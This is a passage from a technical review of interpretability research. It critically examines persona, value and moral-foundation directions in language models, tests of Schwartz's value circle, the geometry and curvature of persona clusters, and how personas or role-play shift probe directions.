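Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, makes the more ambitious claim that intelligence and personality as a whole "occupy distinct subspaces", and that engineers can therefore add or remove a personality without affecting a model's reasoning.

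Wang worked with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model with 24 layers. He kept the first 20 layers fixed and fine-tuned the last four, together with a component that predicts Big Five scores from passages in a character's voice. Another language model had supplied the correct scores. The training loss included the term

‖WᵀW − I‖²

where W contains the weights that read the five traits from an activation. This term is zero only when the five sets of weights are perpendicular and have length 1. Training therefore pushed the trait directions apart, and finding them apart afterwards isn't a discovery about the original model.

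The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.0113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang describes this as about 99% accuracy, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11. Whether that is good depends on how much the characters' scores vary. Always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of 0.04 if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.01 if the standard deviation were 0.1.

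Wang's evidence for distinct subspaces is a t-SNE plot of 1,000 character embeddings, coloured by openness. t-SNE doesn't preserve angles, so the plot can't show that two directions are perpendicular. The plot also includes no reasoning tasks. At most, it shows that characters with similar openness scores lie near one another after training.

A second experiment added a "villain" vector at different layers and strengths. At some settings around layers 14 to 16, the model sounded villainous while its text remained coherent. But coherent text can contain faulty reasoning, and Wang reports no reasoning benchmark scores. He also doesn't measure the angle between a personality vector and a reasoning vector. Even a right angle would be weak evidence, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default.

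Benchmark scores provide more direct evidence against a clean separation between personality and reasoning. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared models steered towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. Steering openness and extraversion changed capability scores by about 12% on average, and steering neuroticism changed them by 4%. Changing a model's personality can therefore change how well it performs, but this doesn't prove that personality and reasoning share directions inside the model, since a persona could also lower scores by making answers shorter or less careful.

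## Do value directions follow the patterns that psychologists describe?

Psychologists have found patterns in what people value. Someone who prizes obedience usually prizes tradition as well, and tends to care less about novelty. If a model's value directions followed the same patterns, engineers could use them to predict the side effects of steering a value. Researchers have compared value directions with two psychological theories. The match is partial for one and doubtful for the other, and in both cases the texts used to compute the directions may explain part of the result.

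### Two theories of human values

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, published in 1992, arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. In the 20-value version common in language research, achievement lies next to power over people and opposite being a dependable member of one's group. Freedom to decide one's own actions lies opposite complying with rules. Schwartz based the circle on questionnaires, and people's answers fit it only approximately.

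Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, proposes five foundations of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. Care and fairness are called individualizing because they protect individuals, and the other three are called binding because they hold groups together. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) gives the correlations between the five scores for 1,282 Norwegians. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between individualizing and binding foundations were only 0.08 to 0.37.

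### Testing the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors fit Schwartz's circle. They spaced the 20 values evenly, 18 degrees apart, so that two values k steps apart have an expected cosine of

T = cos(18° × k)

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The researchers built 26,428 examples, each consisting of a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that doesn't. Nearly all of the examples (25,517) started as arguments that human annotators had labelled with the values behind them. The argument's conclusion became the question, and its premise became the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the other answer, for instance by objecting that a proposal would cost too much.

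For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 examples and computed a vector with each of seven steering methods. They centred each method's 20 vectors, which also removes any difference between human and machine prose that all the values share. They then computed the rank correlation between the 190 pairwise cosines and the expected ones. The correlation would be 1 if pairs closer together on the circle always had higher cosines.

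Four of the methods, including the difference of means, are based on the positions of the activations. Sparse activation steering compares sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations, SphericalSteer rotates an activation towards the difference of means, and ODESteer moves the activation along a curved path. The other three methods, BiPO (described earlier), OPT and COLD-Steer, are based on the model's output. OPT uses gradient descent to make the value-aligned answer more likely, and COLD-Steer estimates how a small training step would shift the activations. In the table, accuracy gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the steered model picks the value-aligned answer out of two.

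| Method | Fit, Qwen3.5 9B base | Fit, Qwen3.5 9B instruct | Fit, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy gain, Qwen base | Accuracy gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
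| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

In both models, vectors from the activation-based methods fit the circle better than those from the output-based methods. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that output-based methods find shortcuts, vectors that change the answer without capturing the value. Alternatively, each output-based vector may contain the value's direction plus a large arbitrary part, because many different vectors can steer a model equally well. The arbitrary parts would hide any circle among the 20 vectors.

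They also describe the two families of methods as steering about equally well, which is roughly true in Qwen. In Llama, however, three of the four activation-based methods gained 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the output-based methods.

### What the p-values assume

The best correlation, 0.51, has a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, from a standard test that treats the 190 cosines as independent observations. But the cosines come from only 20 vectors, and moving one vector changes 19 of them. Abootorabi and colleagues don't report a permutation test, which would account for this by shuffling the values around the circle thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled order fits as well as the real one.

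For example, suppose the 20 vectors formed two tight clusters pointing in opposite directions, each containing the ten values from one half of the circle. The rank correlation would be 0.55, and the standard test would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴. But there are 92,378 ways to divide 20 values into two groups of ten, and ten of them cut the circle in half, so a random division would fit this well about once in 9,000 tries. A correlation of 0.51 would probably remain significant in a permutation test, but correlations around 0.2 are less secure than their p-values suggest.

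The same case also means that a correlation near 0.5 doesn't establish that the vectors are arranged in a circle. Vectors that formed only two groups, such as self-interest and concern for others, could produce a correlation just as high.

### Arguments with several labels

The labels are a bigger concern because the same argument can count towards several values. The source dataset has 9,324 arguments but produced 25,517 examples, so the average argument counts towards at least 2.7 values. If annotators saw both caring and equality in an argument for foreign aid, that argument could contribute to both vectors and make them more similar. Part of the circle could then come from the annotators' sense of which values belong together.

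Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with new samples in which about half the examples had only one label. In Qwen, the fit fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse activation steering and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference of means. In Llama, the fit for the difference of means fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. The raw activations also fit less well on the new samples, which the researchers take as a sign that the mix of examples had changed. But we would also expect both to drop if arguments with several labels had produced part of the original fit.

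Exact wording matters less. When a language model paraphrased every question and answer, the difference of means still had a correlation of 0.46 in Qwen and 0.49 in Llama.

### Size, family and instruction tuning

Larger models fitted the circle better with the difference of means. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, and from 0.24 to 0.33 between the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. With the raw activations, the correlation did not rise steadily with model size.

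The differences between model families are less certain. Abootorabi and colleagues report scores of 0.20 for Falcon 7B, 0.32 for Mistral 7B, 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for Qwen3.5 9B, and conclude that newer families usually fit better. But their comparison of steering methods gives 0.50 for the same method in the same Llama model, which would put Llama ahead of Qwen. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee a better fit, since Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38 and the much smaller Qwen3.5 4B scored 0.41.

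In Qwen3.5 9B, every method fitted less well after instruction tuning, but this is only one pair of models and the effect may not be general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs using a different measure, which was how well a model's activations separate moral text from text about social conventions. Instruction tuning reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, but increased it for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B. The weaker fit in Qwen3.5 could therefore come from the way Qwen models are trained.

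### Steering one value and measuring the other 19

If the geometry affects behaviour, steering towards one value should help its neighbours more than its opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19, which gives 380 numbers per method. Some vectors raise accuracy on almost everything, and some values are easy to improve. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted each steered value's average and each measured value's average. They then multiplied each remaining number R by the expected cosine for that pair and took the average:

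transfer score = (1/380) Σ R(steered, measured) × cos(18° × k)

The score is positive when neighbours gain more than opposites, so a positive score doesn't establish Abootorabi and colleagues' claim that steering suppresses the opposites. Suppose steering towards caring raises accuracy by 12 points on tolerance and 6 points on dominance, and the average gain is 9. Subtracting the average gives +3 and −3, which matches the theory even though the model has also become better at choosing dominance.

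The activation-based methods transferred more in line with Schwartz's circle than the output-based methods, which scored close to zero. Across the 14 combinations of seven methods and two models, the transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the fit to the circle and 0.78 with the accuracy gain on the steered value. For a second transfer score, based on Schwartz's broader groups of values, the correlation with the fit to the circle was 0.18 higher than the correlation with the accuracy gain.

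With 14 points, a gap of 0.06 is too small to show which measure predicts better. The transfer numbers are also noisy, because Abootorabi and colleagues set aside only 20 of each value's 200 examples for testing. An argument labelled with two values could also appear in one value's training set and the other's test set, unless the researchers kept such cases apart. These shared arguments would then increase transfer between neighbouring values for the same reason that they increase the values' cosines.

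### A component that moral foundations share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied the second theory in small open models from the research institute Ai2. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones with similar length, structure and topic. The six probe directions would nearly coincide if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and would be close to perpendicular if it represented the foundations as unrelated.

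In OLMo-2 1B, the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 at layer 7, and every pair had a positive cosine. Six non-moral probes trained the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013. So the moral directions share a component that these other directions lack.

In a third set of probes, Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences, instead of matched sentences for each, and the average cosine rose to 0.53. The common set alone can therefore create a large overlap. Yu and colleagues compare all their foundations with one set of texts about social conventions, so some of the overlap between their directions may come from that shared set.

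The shared component may not be moral. Reblitz-Richardson points out that moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and leaves the comparison with emotional but non-moral text to future work. The choice of non-moral concepts may also matter, because the six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, whereas tense, sentiment and topic have little in common. A set of related non-moral concepts, such as six sports or six illnesses, might also share a component.

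The directions also depend heavily on the dataset. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-of-means directions from the original sentences and again from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, lower than the average of 0.41 between directions for different foundations within the original dataset. Noise must account for some of this gap, because there were only five scenarios per foundation.

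### Moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also trained 15 probes on dilemmas, one for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. If the model builds its representation of a dilemma from the two foundations, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane spanned by their directions. The squared length of the dilemma direction's projection onto that plane is the share of the direction that the two foundations account for.

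This share averaged 9.1% across the layers of OLMo-2 1B, compared with 3.9% for planes from foundations not involved in the dilemma and about 0.1% expected for a random direction. Two dilemmas also had more similar directions when they shared a foundation. At the layer where the difference was largest, the average cosine was 0.27 for pairs that shared a foundation and 0.20 for pairs that didn't.

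The two foundations contributed about equally to most dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself rather than a verdict on it, but a text that mentions two moral concerns could produce the same balance. The 91% of the direction that the foundations don't account for may not represent conflict either. The dilemmas are small stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements, so some of the difference is probably stylistic. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs, which makes its direction noisy.

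### Do the foundations form two groups?

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign that the foundations form individualizing and binding groups. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. The experiment couldn't have produced a significant result, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the theory's split had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10. The actual p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80.

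Yu and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of moral foundations in 14 models by projecting labelled Reddit posts onto the direction between the two. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was far from all the other foundations. The foundations therefore form roughly three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness, loyalty and authority together.

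The cosines from Reblitz-Richardson show much the same pattern. At layer 7, loyalty and authority were the most similar pair (0.33), and fairness was closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). So two studies with different models, texts and methods point to a similar arrangement, which differs from the human one. Among the Norwegians, fairness and authority were the most weakly correlated pair (0.08). The comparison with humans is loose, because a correlation between people's scores is a different quantity from an angle between directions.

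Abootorabi and colleagues did find some support for the two groups, in a smaller test with 1,200 examples from Reddit.

| Study | Models | Directions | Groups tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Three OLMo models | Probes, moral against matched neutral sentences | Care, fairness, liberty / loyalty, authority, sanctity | No detectable difference |
| Yu and colleagues | 14 models, 7B to 70B | Difference of means between two foundations | Care, fairness / loyalty, authority, sanctity | A different grouping |
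| Abootorabi and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Four activation-based methods | Care, equality / proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity | Cosines 0.04 to 0.10 higher within groups |

The definition of the groups could explain much of the disagreement. Abootorabi and colleagues used a revised version of the theory that splits fairness into equality, which stays with care, and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve, which joins loyalty and authority. If models represent part of fairness near authority, the revised groups will fit them better. They give no p-value for this result, and a permutation test couldn't have reached 0.05 here either. There are 15 ways to divide six foundations into a pair and a group of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.067.

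### Steering moral foundations

Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable. They computed each direction from about 200 short invented scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In the base models, the gap between posts about a foundation and the comparison texts was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The median AUC was 0.61 for authority, the most separable foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty. These figures are low compared with the 0.945 of Tam's probe for political party, but moving from invented scenarios to real posts is a demanding test, and the directions passed it.

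Yu and colleagues also found that adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the steering strength, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. They chose the layer with the strongest effect each time, and their main results cover only the steered foundation, so scores for other foundations may have changed too.

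In an experiment by Andersen and Dichas, a loyalty vector raised Gemma 4 E4B's scores for loyalty by 5.7 points, authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, on a scale from 6 to 36. This is weak evidence that these three binding foundations belong together, because the vector came from a single pair of sentences and a vector for the individualizing foundations also raised all three scores.

Yu and colleagues also connected the two theories. They steered models from authority towards care, then gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. This steering should raise scores for universalism and benevolence and lower scores for tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader scores, 64 of 84 changes (76%) went in the predicted direction.

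The 84 changes aren't independent tests, since the broader scores overlap with the narrower ones. The scoring also centres each model's answers, so a rise in some values forces a fall in others. Eight of the 14 models got all six changes right, while the base version of Mistral 7B got none.

### Value structure or shared topics?

One explanation for these patterns is that models have learned how values relate in people, for instance that someone who wants power often wants achievement too. Another is that the directions reflect which words and topics occur together in text. The two are hard to separate, because people who hold compatible values also write about them together.

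If value directions reflect topics, the directions for conflicting values such as freedom and obedience should be similar, because writers often discuss them in the same passage. If value directions reflect the structure of human values, those directions should differ. In OLMo-2 1B, the directions for liberty and authority had a cosine of 0.39 at the last layer, the second highest of the 15 pairs, which favours the topic explanation. But these probes, like the BACH-V probes, detect whether a text raises a concern, not the writer's view of it.

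The results for Schwartz's circle are harder to explain by topic alone. Both answers in an example respond to the same question, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the question's topic. If that topic produced the fit, subtraction should have weakened it, but the correlation in Qwen rose from 0.22 for the raw activations to 0.46 for the difference of means. The fit could still come from words in the value-aligned answers, such as "safety" or "equality". Negative cosines between opposite values don't rule this out, because centring alone can produce them.

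A useful check would be to compute the 20 vectors from word counts or text embeddings and compare them with the same circle, but none of these studies reports doing so. If those vectors fitted the circle as well as the ones from activations, the content of the examples would be enough to explain the result. They might, given how well text embeddings separated the two US parties' statements.

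## How spread out, curved and stable are the clusters?

Most of the directions described so far run from one average to another. Averages don't show how widely individual examples scatter, whether the points follow a curve, or whether the same direction still applies when the model takes on another persona. Wide scatter, curvature or a change of direction between personas would each make a single straight vector less reliable.

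### How many directions carry the spread

A cluster's covariance matrix describes its variance along each axis and the way its coordinates vary together. If we rotate the axes to match the cluster's principal components, the matrix reduces to one variance, λ, for each axis. The sum of these variances, the trace, is the cluster's total variance. It equals the average squared distance between the examples and their mean. The participation ratio measures roughly how many directions carry that variance:

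participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

A round cluster with variances of 2, 2 and 2 has a participation ratio of 36/12 = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 have the same total, but the ratio is 36/18 = 2 because one direction has most of the variance. The denominator is the squared Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix, so the ratio also equals (trace / Frobenius norm)².

Im and Li report both quantities in an appendix. For each persona in the Anthropic dataset, they recorded Llama 2 7B's last-layer activations for the statements that fit the persona and rescaled them to an average length of 1. Averaged over personas, the squared distance from the mean was 0.227 and the Frobenius norm was 0.058, which implies (0.227/0.058)², or about 15, effective directions out of 4,096.

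The clusters are fairly compact, with a typical statement about 0.48 from its persona's mean, but they are far from spherical. Im and Li's theory of DPO assumes round Gaussian clusters, with the same variance in every direction. A round cluster with a total variance of 0.227 would have a covariance matrix with a Frobenius norm of only 0.0035, about a sixteenth of the measured value. Im and Li conclude that a Gaussian describes the clusters well enough. That could be true of a long, narrow Gaussian, but the total variance and Frobenius norm aren't enough to test it. For example, the participation ratio, which is calculated from these two figures, is 2 both for points around a circle and for points filling a disc.

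A cluster's shape determines how much its spread matters. If 15 directions shared the variance equally, the standard deviation along each would be 0.12, compared with 0.007 in every direction for a round cluster. Statements for and against a trait could overlap a lot if the line between their means ran along one of these directions, but hardly at all if it ran at right angles to all 15. Later sections discuss variance as a condition in Im and Li's theorems and as a possible predictor of steering reliability.

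The figure of 15 is an estimate from averages, so individual personas may differ widely from it. If half had 4 effective directions and half had 34, with equal Frobenius norms, the averages would still give 15.

Sample size is a smaller concern. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples strongly bias the participation ratio and proposes a correction. For bell-shaped data, 1/(measured ratio) is roughly 1/(true ratio) + 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With 500 statements per persona, a measured value of 15.3 corresponds to a true value of about 15.8, while a perfectly round cluster would have measured about 450. Noise in averaged vectors instead raises the ratio, because it adds a little variance in every direction (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). This is a problem for sets of averages,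 such as role vectors, but not for activations from single statements.

### A map of 2,000 personas

A cluster with a low participation ratio can be flat or curved. In *PersonaManifold*, Rui Xu and two colleagues looked for curvature in the arrangement of personas. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B about 2,000 character descriptions, 500 of them for literary characters. The models answered 40 questions as each character about everyday situations, such as what to do with an envelope of cash in a hotel hallway. To represent each persona as one point, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of each of its answers and subtracted the average for answers without a persona.

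Two estimators put the dimensionality of this cloud of points at 15 to 23. The similarity to the 15 directions above is a coincidence, because those directions describe how statements vary within a persona, while this estimate describes how personas differ from each other.

To measure distances within the cloud, the researchers linked each point to its roughly 100 nearest neighbours. The geodesic distance between two personas is the length of the shortest route along these links. A step counts as longer if nearby personas rarely differ in that direction.

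They estimated curvature by comparing neighbourhoods. For two linked personas at distance d, they calculated W, the smallest average distance needed to move one persona's neighbours onto the other's:

curvature = 1 − W/d

On a flat sheet, moving a patch of neighbours from one persona to the other shifts every point by the same distance, so W equals d and the curvature is 0. On a sphere the neighbours move less far, so the curvature is positive, and on a saddle they move further, so it is negative. Professional personas such as teachers and engineers tended to have positive curvature, and fictional characters negative curvature. These differences persisted among personas with similar numbers of close neighbours, so crowding alone doesn't explain them.

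The geodesic distances also predicted behaviour somewhat better than straight-line distances. The test was to predict, for 10,000 triples of personas, which of two personas behaved more like the third on a separate set of questions. In Llama, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and geodesic distance 68.2%, where chance is 50%. The gains in the other two models were 5.1 and 5.5 percentage points. But a flat measure that rescales each direction by its overall spread reached 64.3% in Llama, so more than a third of the gain there can be achieved without curvature.

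### Steering along a curved path

Straight-line steering between two personas adds a weighted average of their vectors to the model's activations, with equal weights at the midpoint. Geodesic steering in *PersonaManifold* instead finds the shortest route through the linked personas, smooths it into a curve and picks ten points along it. It scales each point to a length between those of the two end vectors and adds the result to the activations.

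In one example, a straight line and a curve both ran from a conflict-averse paediatrician to a combative trial lawyer, and the model answered a question about a colleague who criticised its work in a meeting. Halfway along the straight line, the model both welcomed the criticism and strongly rejected it. Halfway along the curve, it calmly accepted the valid points and proposed a follow-up meeting to present its evidence.

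The consistency score in the table is the average cosine similarity between text embeddings of a steered model's replies over 20 turns. High-deviation pairs come from the quarter of persona pairs with the largest geodesic distance relative to straight-line distance, and low-deviation pairs come from the quarter with the smallest.

| Model | High deviation, straight | High deviation, curved | Low deviation, straight | Low deviation, curved |
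|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

A model that kept repeating itself would also score well on this measure, but human ratings are more reassuring. Three annotators rated the naturalness of the dialogues out of 5. For high-deviation pairs, the average was 3.91 with the curved path and 3.18 with the straight one. For low-deviation pairs, the averages were 3.72 and 3.65.

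The improvement seems real, but it may have little to do with curvature. The researchers also tried jumping from one measured persona to the next along the route, without smoothing the route. This scored 0.67, 0.65 and 0.66 on the high-deviation pairs, which is most of the gain in Llama and Qwen and all of it in Mistral. Steering towards an actual character's vector may work better than steering towards a blend of two. That would also be true in a flat space with gaps where no character lies.

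Other comparisons of straight and curved steering have a different weakness. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the curved method changes only the top 64 principal components of an activation, while the straight method replaces the whole activation and so discards whatever else it contained about the prompt.

### What a flat cloud could produce

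Routes through a finite set of points are longer than straight lines even when the space is flat. Suppose two personas lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the only intermediate point is at (2, 1.5). The route has length 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, or 1.25 times the straight-line distance of 4. In *PersonaManifold*, this ratio was most often between 1.15 and 1.25.

*Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) proves that such routes approximate true distances along a surface if every part of the surface has a sample point nearby. Two thousand personas can't meet this condition in 20 dimensions, where even a grid with two points per side needs more than a million points. *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning* (2007) describes how route-based methods also become unstable when noise scatters points widely around the surface.

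The geodesic and straight-line distances are also in different units, because only the geodesic distance divides each step by the local spread. Unless the researchers rescaled one of them, the ratio between the two distances would vary even across a perfectly flat cloud whenever personas were more spread out in one region than in another.

On artificial data, the method's distances had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with the true ones. But the test surfaces were a rolled-up sheet and a sphere, each with two dimensions and 5,000 points. A more relevant control would be 2,000 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in flat space, with the same covariance as the personas. If those points also gave ratios near 1.2 and a mixture of positive and negative curvature, the persona measurements would not be evidence of a curved space.

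Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, report similar distortion in activations for four behaviours, including wealth-seeking and power-seeking. They trained networks to compress an activation into a short code and expand it again. For pairs of codes, they divided the length of the shortest path between them, measured after expansion, by the straight-line distance between the codes. This ratio can be high without any curvature, because an expansion that tripled every distance in a flat space would give a ratio of 3. Differences between behaviours could still be informative if their codes had comparable scales.

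PCA plots can also mislead, since they sometimes show waves that are not in the data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists noise, small misalignments and smooth change over time or space among the causes. A curve in the first two or three components therefore needs support from another kind of test.

### A curve with a known answer

The best demonstration of curvature comes from numbers rather than personas. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution, so the researchers could test how its activations changed with the mean. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations followed a smooth curve in PCA plots.

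Probe results, which don't depend on the plots, also show that flat boundaries separated the classes well. The probes identified the mean with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby values and became less accurate farther along the curve. Classes can therefore be highly separable even when the direction that distinguishes neighboring means changes along the curve.

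In a second result, Sarfati and colleagues used steering to try to change the mean of the model's predictions without changing their spread. They took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them halfway along the straight line towards 700. The predictions centred near 500 but were spread much too widely. Following the curve instead changed the mean and kept the spread closer to 100.

The predictions also widened when the numbers in the list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700, and they took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. The straight path may therefore have led to something like uncertainty about the mean, rather than to a state that is meaningless for the model.

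This is good evidence against the view that all concepts are straight directions, but it can't establish how personas are arranged. A mean can take any value in a range, and the researchers knew the right answer at every point. Nobody knows what should lie halfway between a paediatrician and a lawyer, or whether a model has a continuous range of characters between them.

### Does a direction survive a change of persona?

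If a persona only added the same vector to every activation, directions between concepts would stay the same, because the added vector would cancel when we subtracted "bad" from "good". Kozlowski and colleagues, whose truth and morality probes we described earlier, also tested this with ordinary vocabulary.

They put each of 9,493 common English words into five short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations at the end of the prompts. They repeated this with four system prompts: none, a helpful assistant, a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican. For each system prompt, they also computed 33 semantic axes, such as soft–hard and good–bad, by averaging the differences between the words in ten pairs of opposites. The main results are for layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

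With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis had almost no correlation with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). With either persona, words nearer the persona's own end of the political axis were also nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative persona.

The angle between the two axes also differed, as did the angles between some less obviously partisan axes. "Collective" had a cosine of 0.35 with "strong" for the liberal persona and was almost perpendicular to it for the conservative one. Most pairs changed much less. Across all 528 pairs, the cosine differed by 0.099 on average, which is about 6 degrees for nearly perpendicular axes. The average difference was only 0.048 when the researchers averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead of using the last one, so part of the effect is specific to the point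 where the model is about to answer.

Noise can't explain the pattern. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven more models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the changes in cosine had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. They also trained simple word embeddings separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas.

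The changes carried over to steering. The researchers pushed activations along one axis and measured how the model rated words on another, for example whether a push towards "soft" made words seem better. Angles measured with the same persona predicted these side effects with correlations of 0.59 (liberal) and 0.74 (conservative). Angles from the opposite persona were less accurate but still useful predictors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.57.

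Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that a persona reorganises the space. A more modest explanation is that the underlying directions stay fixed and the words move. Suppose the first coordinate represents politics and the second represents goodness. With the liberal persona, "liberal" might lie at (1, 0.4) and "conservative" at (−1, −0.4), so the axis between them has a cosine of 0.37 with goodness. If the conservative persona moves the words to (1, −0.4) and (−1, 0.4), the cosine becomes −0.37 because the liberal–conservative axis has turned relative to a fixed goodness direction.

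The earlier probe results fit this explanation quite well. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements mostly held up, which suggests that the truth and morality directions were still in place. One exception was a truth probe built from sparse-autoencoder features, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative persona.

Whichever explanation is right, a probe's accuracy on uncontroversial statements doesn't show that it will work on contested ones. Anyone monitoring a model with a probe therefore needs to test the probe on contested statements and with several personas.

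A conversation can have a similar effect without any instruction to adopt a persona. When Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day", both a factuality direction and an ethics direction reversed. They then added opposite-day examples to the data used to find the factuality direction, so that it wouldn't depend on which answer the model was supposed to give. The new direction still reversed during a role-play about the model's consciousness, but only for questions on that subject. In a scripted debate between two AIs, the scores swung back and forth as the sides took turns. Replaying a conversation written by another model was enough to cause a reversal, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

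Neutral instructions can also affect how well a truth probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic problem transferred poorly to factual questions when the prompt contained no instructions. When the prompt included an instruction to assess whether statements were true, the same kind of probe reached an AUC of 0.96.

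### Small pushes and large ones

Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 10, and a steering vector is tangent to the circle at the starting point. A push of 1 unit leaves the activation 0.05 units outside the circle, a push of 5 units leaves it 1.2 units outside, and a push of 10 units leaves it 4.1 units outside. For small pushes, doubling the strength roughly quadruples this distance.

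If persona directions are good local approximations, modest steering should work about as well as it would in a flat space. Problems should appear when a researcher steers strongly or tries to move between very different characters. If the space curves too sharply for these approximations to hold, even modest steering can go wrong, because a vector computed in one region may point the wrong way in another.

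Failure under strong steering doesn't show which of these views is right, because even a flat cloud of activations has an edge that a large enough push will pass. Later layers can also respond unevenly to a steady push. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the curvature of a model's response to steering mainly to this later computation, which is separate from the shape of the cluster.

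For personas, the evidence fits the local view better. In simulations by Raval and colleagues, curved steering had a clear advantage mainly where they had built in strong curvature. Straight vectors for single traits are also fairly durable. Those that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted early in pre-training still worked in the finished model. The gains in *PersonaManifold* were small for pairs of characters connected by a nearly straight route, which fits the local view, though gaps between characters would have the same effect.

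A steering vector's effect is local to a stage of the conversation as well as to a range of steering strengths. Lampinen and colleagues steered along the same direction at different points in a conversation and got very different effects. A vector that works on the Assistant at the start of a conversation may therefore need retesting after a long role-play, even at low strength.

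## What does the geometry predict about steering?

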